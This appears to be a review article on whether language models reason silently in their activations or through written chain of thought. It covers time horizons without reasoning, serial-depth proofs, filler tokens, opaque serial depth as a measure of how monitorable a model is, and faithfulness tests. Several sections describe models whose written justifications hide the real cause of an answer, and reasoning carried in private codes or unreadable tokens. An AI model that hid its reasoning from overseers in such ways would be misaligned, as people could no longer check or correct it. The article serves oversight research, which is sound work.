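On four-hop questions, every model did about as well as guessing. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini include a boost from adding meaningless filler after the question. Without it, Gemini got 46% and 18%. (In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler also raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition maths from 45% to 51%.) Gemini's scores are also less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, and put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the results at a bit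 less than 10%.

Very little of the failure comes from not knowing the facts. Opus 4.5 answered the single steps correctly 99.7% of the time. If combining two facts added no errors, it should have got about 0.997 × 0.997, or 99%, of the two-hop questions right, but it did worse than Opus 4. When it could write out its reasoning, it got 96.8% of all the questions right.

The number of steps doesn't fully explain the difficulty either. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it needed, so it only had to match strings, not recall anything. With the tables and the problem repeated in the prompt, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. This fits the idea that much of the difficulty lies in recalling one fact after another within a limited number of layers.

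Models were also better at adding up several remembered numbers than at following a chain of the same number of facts. The numbers in a sum don't depend on one another, so a model can retrieve them all at once. But the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

Models have improved on these questions faster than some careful observers expected. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning, and he proposed two tests for the end of 2025. The easier one was to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini got this right 80% of the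 time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

### Measuring silent reasoning in minutes

Counting hops works well for chains of facts, but it isn't obvious how many hops a geometry problem has. A 50% time horizon puts different tasks on one scale, the time they take people. If a model's horizon is ten minutes, it solves about half of the tasks that take people ten minutes. The no-CoT horizon is the same measure for a model that must answer without written reasoning.

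To estimate a horizon, researchers fit a curve to the model's results. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time people need for a task and $p(t)$ is the model's chance of solving it. The horizon is $h$, because $p$ is exactly ½ when $t = h$. The number $k$ says how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers choose $h$ and $k$ so that the curve matches the results as closely as possible.

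Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on maths problems when it answered without writing out any reasoning. The horizon is based on how long the problems take people, and Opus 4.5 itself estimated those times for a typical competition entrant. The paper also found that horizons had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, the best models would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026.

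GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, seems to have gone well past this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths, against 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure, since Astra could have recalled the answers to any problems that were in its training data.

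A broader test gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 sets of tasks from an earlier study, *Think Fast*, and concludes that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same method had given GPT-5.5 a horizon of 3 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

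The estimate is very rough because Astra did too well, scoring at least 98% on ten of the task sets. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, researchers need tasks that it often fails, preferably long ones. The suite had few of these, so the fitted curve was almost flat. On the 31 sets with short answers, the best fit had a horizon of 2.5 hours and a $k$ of only 0.276. That curve implausibly predicts that Astra would solve about 35% of tasks that take people 25 hours, all without writing a word.

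The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. With only three imaginary sets, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the horizon was 43 minutes. When they left out the sets on which Astra's scores hardly varied, instead of adding sets, the horizon was 9 minutes. That is probably too low, because this method discards the tasks Astra was best at.

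A reader of the post asked what evidence supported the zeros. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some fairly short puzzles, and that a silent horizon of 32 hours was implausible from the start. Both points seem right, but the headline figure still depends heavily on tasks that nobody ran.

The horizon for 80% success changes much less, from 1 minute without the imaginary tasks to 1.5 minutes with them, because it depends on short tasks, which the suite does contain. Astra can therefore solve some problems that take people half an hour, but it is reliable only on much shorter ones.

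A time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model's reasoning would be if someone could write it out. A person may spend 20 minutes on a problem because they must recall a theorem, do slow arithmetic and check for mistakes. A model may recall the theorem instantly and do much of the arithmetic in parallel, so it could solve the same problem in fairly few steps.

### From ten look-ups to Sudoku

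Scores on individual tasks don't depend on the curve and show more clearly what changed. These are the results on some of the tasks that require reasoning, again without any written steps.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37% | 70% |
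| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle similar to Sudoku) | 3% | 15% |

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Astra got a different instruction, to answer from immediate recall, and one attempt per question instead of eight. But it used no hidden reasoning tokens, and these differences seem unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%. Astra's architecture may explain some of the rise.

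The look-up result is perhaps the most informative about serial steps, because each look-up needs the result of the one before, and Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten. Contamination is a better explanation for the maths score, since competition problems and their solutions circulate widely. When Liu and colleagues altered the numbers in problems, smaller models sometimes gave the answer to the original problem, so contamination is a real possibility.

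Sudoku scores hardly improved. One explanation is that each step in a chain of look-ups determines the next, whereas a hard Sudoku often requires trying a number, finding a contradiction several steps later and going back. The scores on Sudoku and KenKen therefore fit fairly well with Nwadike and colleagues' argument that open-ended search needs written steps.

The chess score fits it less well. People also solve chess puzzles by trying moves and rejecting them, yet Astra's score more than doubled. Astra may search a few moves ahead in its activations, or it may recognise patterns from the many games in its training data, which would be closer to recall. We can't tell which from accuracy alone. Someone would have to find the rejected moves inside the model and change them, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas.

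## Why writing steps down extends what a model can compute

The serial depth of a task is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four people can finish in three rounds. Each person adds a pair, two of them add the results in pairs, and one adds the last two. The sum therefore has a serial depth of three. A treasure hunt with eight clues has a serial depth of eight, and sharing the work doesn't help, because nobody can look for a clue before reading the previous one.

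Each layer of a transformer performs many operations in parallel but only a few in sequence. A longer prompt adds parallel work but no layers, so a 100-layer model can perform roughly the same number of sequential operations on a ten-word question as on a novel. A standard transformer can get around this limit only by writing new tokens.

### A ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the second. Someone swaps pairs of cups and then asks where the ball is. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap needs only its last note and the next swap to work out the new position.

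| Positions swapped | Note |
|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | The ball is at 5. |
| 1 and 3 | The ball is at 5. |
| 4 and 5 | The ball is at 4. |
| 1 and 4 | The ball is at 1. |

Every step is equally easy, so the same model could follow a thousand swaps by writing a thousand notes.

To answer at once, the model has to process all the swaps in one pass. Following the ball from swap to swap would take at least one layer per swap. A better method combines neighboring swaps in pairs, turning each pair into a single rearrangement of the cups, and then keeps combining the results in pairs until one is left. This takes only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

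Some similar puzzles have a shortcut that needs no extra rounds. To know whether a light is on after a thousand presses of its switch, you only need to count the presses, and attention can count in a fixed number of layers. The cup puzzle is harder because the order of the swaps matters. A ball at position 1 ends up at 3 if someone swaps 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3, but at 2 if the swaps are reversed. A more elaborate kind of counting still works for up to four cups, but nobody has found a shortcut for five or more, and most experts believe there isn't one.

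Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this puzzle with five objects. The models solved it when they wrote down steps, but their accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing, when they didn't. The written steps had also given the models more information in training, so Li and colleagues trained others to predict every intermediate result without reading their own earlier predictions. These did much worse than the models that wrote down steps, especially when they had few layers.

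He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many steps a model can compute in a single pass. Models had to give the result of applying up to 128 rearrangements in a row to five objects, using the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that wrote down each intermediate result were right at every length. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models that wrote nothing could keep track of about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, so each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number they could track.

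### What the proofs establish

Theorists usually model a forward pass as a circuit, which is a loop-free network of simple gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) uses gates for "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Under fairly standard assumptions, a transformer that answers without writing steps first can't solve anything outside TC0.

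In 2023, Guhao Feng and colleagues showed that writing out steps lets transformers solve a kind of modular arithmetic that they probably can't solve otherwise. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out more generally how much the number of steps affects what a transformer can solve.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
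|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Any problem that needs one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of *n* |

Li and colleagues prove a similar result by showing how a transformer could imitate any circuit. At each step, the transformer uses attention to look up the values of two earlier gates, then computes the next gate's value and writes it down. A circuit with 5,000 gates takes about 5,000 steps. The circuit's depth doesn't matter, because each written value re-enters the transformer at the bottom layer.

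A very short chain adds little to what a model can compute, because a wide enough circuit could do the same work at once. For example, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten yes-or-no tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it. This doesn't work for a chain of a thousand tokens, because there are far too many possibilities.

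The proofs depend on several idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text, and their results about what written steps add also assume simplified attention and modified layer normalisation. Li and colleagues show that the limit is stricter with fixed precision, when a model that answers at once can't even tell whether a long enough string has an odd number of 1s. The claim that one pass can't handle the cups also assumes that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems that includes the cups, which is widely believed but unproved.

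### How little this says about ordinary tasks

These limits apply when the input grows and the model stays the same. Any given model will fail at some length, but that length may be greater than anyone needs. If eight layers can handle 110 rearrangements, a model with a hundred layers might handle every chain of dependent steps in an ordinary legal or medical question. Many everyday tasks may also require many operations but few that must happen in sequence, as adding eight numbers does.

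A model also won't necessarily learn everything its architecture allows. He and colleagues trained models to write down only every second result, or even fewer, and accuracy stayed at chance. They present this as evidence that the chain has to grow with the input, but a chain half as long as the input does grow with it. A four-layer model can track 30 rearrangements in one pass, so it should have more than enough depth to combine two at a time, and the models probably failed to learn how.

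The same caution applies to their tests of larger models. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 62% of problems with four rotations when it could write steps down, and no more than 3% when it couldn't. Without writing, it did just as badly on related problems that do have a shortcut. Four rotations are also surely too few to use up a large model's depth, so this failure is weak evidence about the limits of a single pass.

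On two sets of competition maths problems, replacing Qwen3-32B's chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy by 82 and 69 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model relied on what it had written, but nobody knows how well the best possible single pass would do on these problems. The proofs apply equally to steps written in a private code.

### Seventeen bits and 65,536 bits

A token holds at most 17 bits and a vector 65,536, so it would take nearly 3,900 tokens to match one vector. Most tokens carry far less than 17 bits because they are predictable. If a model gives "Italy" a probability of 84%, "the" 11% and "Lazio" 4%, the sampled token carries only about 0.76 bits on average.

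Capacity is different from usable information, so the larger capacity of vectors doesn't show that they do nearly all the reasoning. The position of a ball under one of five cups takes only 2.3 bits, which fits easily into one token. A 65,536-bit vector in the top layer can't help the bottom layer of the next pass if it has no way of getting there.

A vector also can't hold more information about a problem than the text it came from, apart from what the model learned in training. A prompt of 100 tokens contains at most 1,700 bits, and computation can't add to that, but the layers can put the information into a more useful form. Similarly, writing down the solution to a Sudoku is useful even though it adds no information in this technical sense, since the starting numbers already determine all the others.

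Text can also contain information that a model can't use. When He and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in models' chains of thought on maths problems, 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains still contained the answer, but the models did no better with the shuffled chains than with no chain at all. Shuffling whole sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the models could still find the sentence that gave the answer.

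### Dots, pauses and counting to 500

According to the generic-compute hypothesis, written steps help only by giving the model more computation. If so, a row of dots should help as much as a chain of thought. In early tests, dots did not help the models studied by Wei and colleagues (2022) or Lanham and colleagues (2023).

Training can change this, according to two studies reviewed in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave models "pause" tokens and found gains on many tasks when the models were trained with them from the start. Introducing the tokens only later in training gave mixed results. Pfau and colleagues (2024) taught small transformers to use dots, but only by training them on worked solutions whose steps can be done in parallel.

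By 2025, some large models benefited from filler without being trained to use it, as in Greenblatt's tests with two-hop and three-hop questions. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. GPT-6 Astra solved 77.1% of the competition maths problems in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* without writing down any steps. Placing the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question raised this by 12.4 points, and placing the numbers from 1 to 1,000 there raised it by 11.6.

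This gain is striking because counting tokens contain nothing about the problem. It comes from width rather than serial depth. Suppose a model has 100 layers. With 500 filler tokens, it has 500 more columns to work in, but the longest path from the question to the answer still runs through only 100 layers. The token "37" is the same whatever the model computed at "36", so it carries no result back to the first layer. If the model instead writes 500 steps that build on one another, the path can run through 50,000 layers.

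Extra columns could still help a model recall several facts or try several methods at once, which is useful in competition maths. They should help much less when each step depends on the result of the one before. Astra's results only partly fit this. On a hashing task, which the study counts as serial, 500 counting tokens added just 3.7 points to a baseline of 20.4%. But counting tokens didn't help much on graduate-level science questions either, and on one task about strategic behaviour, ten of them lowered the score by 14 points.

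Brauer and colleagues looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see how they use filler. When a question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, one number appeared in the early filler columns and the other in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek's accuracy on systems of equations, from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared at the same depths as without filler, but were spread across more columns. In a chain of thought, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

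To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied what it had stored at the filler positions from one question to another. When the model then answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the model uses what it computes at the filler positions, although it also relies on other positions. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if the model needs to work on the question at the filler positions.

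Filler may also help by changing how the model distributes its attention. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points, which depended heavily on the type of filler. A list of animals might help one model on one task and hurt another. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when the filler columns had no access to the question, so computation on the question can't explain it.

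No kind of filler in these tests worked as well as ordinary written reasoning, so extra computation matters, but so does being able to use the result of one step in the next.

### One result at a time, or many

A token can carry one small result back to the bottom layer, while a model that passed vectors back could carry many at once. Xu and Sato (2026) study the effect of this difference in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. Their "latent thought" covers models that feed a vector back as the next input and models that run the same layers repeatedly.

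They describe a problem as a graph in which each node is a small computation that uses the results of earlier nodes. The graph for adding eight numbers has seven additions arranged in three layers, so its depth is three. A chain of thought can evaluate it one addition at a time, in seven steps. Latent thought can do all the additions in a layer at once and finish in three rounds. In general, the number of written steps grows with the size of the graph, while the number of latent rounds grows with its depth. For 1,024 swaps of the cups, that means about a thousand written notes or about ten latent rounds.

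Xu and Sato turn this into a theorem about the classes TCᵏ, which are like TC⁰ except that the depth can grow as (log *n*)ᵏ. With (log *n*)ᵏ rounds, latent thought solves exactly the problems in TCᵏ. With the same number of written steps, a chain of thought can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. Unless the two classes are equal, latent thought can solve more problems in the same number of rounds.

The width of the vectors matters here because they have to hold all the results of a round, so the theorem allows the model to get wider as problems get bigger. A round also takes more computation than a written step, because looped layers recompute every column, whereas a new token adds just one. Xu and Sato argue that the comparison is fair if the concern is waiting time, since written steps leave much of the hardware idle.

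They also find that written reasoning has an advantage on some problems because sampling makes each token partly random. Randomness helps with estimating quantities that are very hard to compute exactly, such as the number of ways to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their latent models have no randomness and can't match chain of thought on some of these problems. The advantage seems to come more from sampling than from words, so a latent model with some randomness added might share it.

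### Measuring the depth between readable steps

If a model can do long serial computations only by writing, people have a chance to read at least some of the intermediate results. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring how far a design departs from this condition by its opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation the model can do without passing through something readable, such as a written token.

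The calculation breaks the model into operations with at most two inputs and counts the operations on the longest path. Adding eight numbers, for example, contributes three operations to that path. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the results range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, since somebody might find a shallower circuit that does the same thing. The comparison between designs is more informative than the exact numbers.

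| Design | What the opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | The number of layers and, very slowly, the length of the text |
| Recurrent network, which passes a vector from each token to the next | The number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| Transformer that feeds vectors back as its next input | The number of layers times the number of vectors fed back |
| Model that can read and rewrite a lasting memory of vectors | The number of times it has used the memory, without limit |

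Opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma writes many tokens at once and improves them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to settle this with a rule that developers could apply before training a model. Roughly, a step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other human-understandable material, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or turned the tokens into a code for something else. For an ordinary transformer, their measure is approximately

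$$D \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the activation vectors, $S$ the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the length of the text adds only 80. If the same model fed back 100 vectors in a row without writing a word, its depth would be about 688,000.

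No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 on this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown little in recent years. The measure has flaws, some of which they acknowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of long chains of trivial operations that probably don't help it reason. More seriously, a chain of thought that training has turned into gibberish still counts as readable, because the rule is based on how developers built the model, not on what it writes. A low figure therefore means that long computations have to pass through tokens, but those tokens may be unreadable.

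OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it. Without chain of thought, Astra's time horizon on competition maths was more than eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra depth could account for much of that increase, since doubling the layers in He and colleagues' small models nearly quadrupled their reach. But better training could also have taught Astra to make more use of its depth, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

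## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Some problems force a model to write down intermediate results, but many questions aren't that hard. On an easy one, a model could settle on its answer in the first forward pass and then write three paragraphs that make no difference to it. Researchers discuss this under the heading of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation matches the process that produced the answer. Their tests often disagree, partly because they test different properties:

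- **Causal need.** Without the text, the model would answer differently or less reliably.
- **Shared meaning.** The model uses the text according to what it means to a reader.
- **Mention.** The text names whatever influenced the answer.

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning, the words can mean the same thing in the model's use as they do to a reader, and the text can show what decided the answer. Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose a model tracks a ball under five cups by writing each position in a private code, with "Tuesday" for the second cup. Its answer depends on these notes, but the code doesn't use words in their usual sense, and a reader can't learn from the notes what decided the answer.

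Suppose a user hints that the capital of Australia is Canberra. The model accepts the hint at once, then writes some true sentences about Sydney and Melbourne. It could answer questions about those sentences, so it understands them in roughly the ordinary way, but they didn't affect its answer and they don't mention the hint. For an example of mention alone, suppose training has made a model open every chain of thought with "The user's suggestion influenced me". The phrase is true whenever a suggestion did influence the model, but the model writes it regardless and would give the same answer without it.

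Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 describes carrying the 1 and leaves out both of the methods it used.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

The standard tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight collections and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged about four sentences. The researchers cut each chain off after every sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full chain, the later sentences probably didn't produce it.

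The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. In the table, a truncation score of 0 means the model gave the same answer wherever the researchers cut off its reasoning, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the text that was cut.

| Task | Truncation score | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
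|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the chain changed the answer fairly often but hardly improved accuracy, so it must have led the model away from right answers nearly as often as towards them. The fact that an answer depends on the chain therefore doesn't imply that the reasoning is good.

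In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the first model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the population own at least four. The answer is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. This is evidence that the model's answer depends on the written reasoning and that the model uses the text with its ordinary meaning, because 6% follows from the altered number by ordinary arithmetic.

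Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the chains of thought without showing it the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the original wording probably didn't carry hidden information that the model needed to reach its answer.

Model size mattered too. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models relied less on the text as they got larger and as the sums got easier. The simplest explanation is that a model depends on its written steps when it can't reach the answer without them. A low score then mostly reflects how easy the question was for that model. Someone who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out a correct explanation of why. So a low score doesn't show that the text is false, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge.

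### Which sentences change the answer

Truncating a model's reasoning can hide the effect of a sentence that plans later steps. If a model writes "I'll convert this to decimal first", it may need twenty more sentences to do the conversion. Researchers who stop it straight after the plan will get a wrong answer and conclude that the plan did nothing, even if all the later steps depended on it.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model carry on. They studied 20 chains of thought on hard maths problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started again from just before it. They set aside replacements that were too similar to the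 original sentence and defined its importance as

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the final answer when the model continues from sentence $S$, and $A'$ is the final answer when it writes a different sentence $T$ instead. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero if both versions lead to the same answers equally often, and it grows as they come apart. Suppose the model gets a problem right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, and always makes the same error otherwise. The importance is then 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.2), or about 0.55 bits.

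In one chain, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started from the fact that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of reaching 19 fell over several sentences, then jumped at the thirteenth, where it decided to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430, calculated that this takes 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20 and eventually found the reason. Forcing an answer at the thirteenth sentence doesn't reveal that sentence's importance at all, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

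On average, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. When the model was forced to answer, calculations ranked highest. Both rankings could be right, because a calculation supplies the answer, but the plan before it may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

This is unusually good evidence that the text has causal effects. Both sets of continuations start from the same text, and therefore from the same activations, so they differ only in the words sampled next. It is weaker evidence of how much the text matters in general, because Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where one sentence is most likely to change the result. They also left out the part of each chain after the answer had settled.

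However, replacing one sentence can understate its importance. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up, points out that reasoning models often restate a deleted idea later in the chain, so it adds a measure of what happens when the idea never comes back.

### When the answer is already in the activations

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. The first was a probe that could combine the activations of all the tokens so far, which they used because linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing. The second was to stop the model and make it answer immediately. The third was a monitor, another language model that read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the first model had committed to.

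The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The easier questions came from MMLU and mainly required recall. The harder ones came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. For R1, the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much less clear.

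One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident of R1's answer before R1 had written anything, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. Then R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and the text and the probe's prediction switched to a different answer at about the same time.

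Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative, which seems too strong. A model that strongly favours an answer may still benefit from checking it, and the Python example shows that even 90% confidence can be misplaced. But going through the same options three times with no change in confidence looks like wasted effort. On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

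They also counted the steps where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2% of steps in chains where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. Expressions of doubt are therefore somewhat informative, but a single "wait" doesn't reliably show that the model's answer is in doubt. Such remarks also didn't consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's output.

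Even on hard questions, models sometimes settle on their final answer well before they finish reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on several harder benchmarks, about 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the model's last change of answer. Those tokens may be less redundant than this suggests, because the last change can only be identified once the chain is finished. Some may serve as checks, just as someone who adds up a bill and checks it twice without finding a mistake does most of the work after reaching the final answer.

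The most direct evidence that a model can make a decision before writing its reasoning comes from tool use, such as choosing whether to call a search engine. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model then often wrote a justification for the new decision, and a reader could not tell from it that the change to the activations was the real cause.

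*Why2Speak* (2026), however, probed activations at four points along the chain in models that can either act or abstain, and found that this decision formed late. It also warns that probes near the end of a chain may only be detecting what the model has just written.

A probe can also pick up what the model is about to write, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) showed in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. A model comparing several suspects must represent a suspect's name just before writing it, whether or not it eventually names that person as the culprit, so a probe for the final answer could respond to the name alone. Han, Kim and Jeon therefore trained two probes at the token just before a model named a wrong candidate, one to predict the next name and one to predict the final answer.

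On artificial logic puzzles, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time for a small Qwen model, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second probe was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it. The probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the answer, but was right 85.7% of the time one token before it.

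The result reversed for another Qwen model on MMLU questions, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. Han and colleagues don't know why, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all differed. One plausible explanation is that the puzzles required reasoning, whereas the model could recall many of the MMLU answers. That would fit the contrast Boppana and colleagues found and mean that their MMLU results aren't just an artefact of reading the next word.

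### Traces from the wrong maze

All of this leaves open whether the words mean to the model what they mean to us. In ordinary English this is hard to check, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used text with an exact meaning. They trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, the models wrote out a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the cell with the lowest value of

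$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$, and $h(n)$ is the distance from cell $n$ to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell four steps from the start, with the goal three columns and two rows away, has a value of 4 + 5 = 9. The trace records each cell when the algorithm adds it to its list or finishes with it, so a program can check every line.

One group of models learned from 500,000 mazes with correct traces. A second group got the same mazes and the same correct paths, but each trace came from a different maze. A third group got no traces.

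| Traces in training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths widened the gap. The models trained on correct traces then solved 89.6% of the mazes, while those trained on swapped traces solved 99.5% and still produced no valid traces. When the researchers trained models on a different type of maze and tested them on cave-like ones, the models solved 62.1% with correct traces and 95.4% with swapped ones.

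A trace from a different maze contains no intermediate results for this one, so its content can't be what helps. The extra columns may help, as they do with filler tokens. The regular format may also help, because accuracy dipped when the researchers swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them.

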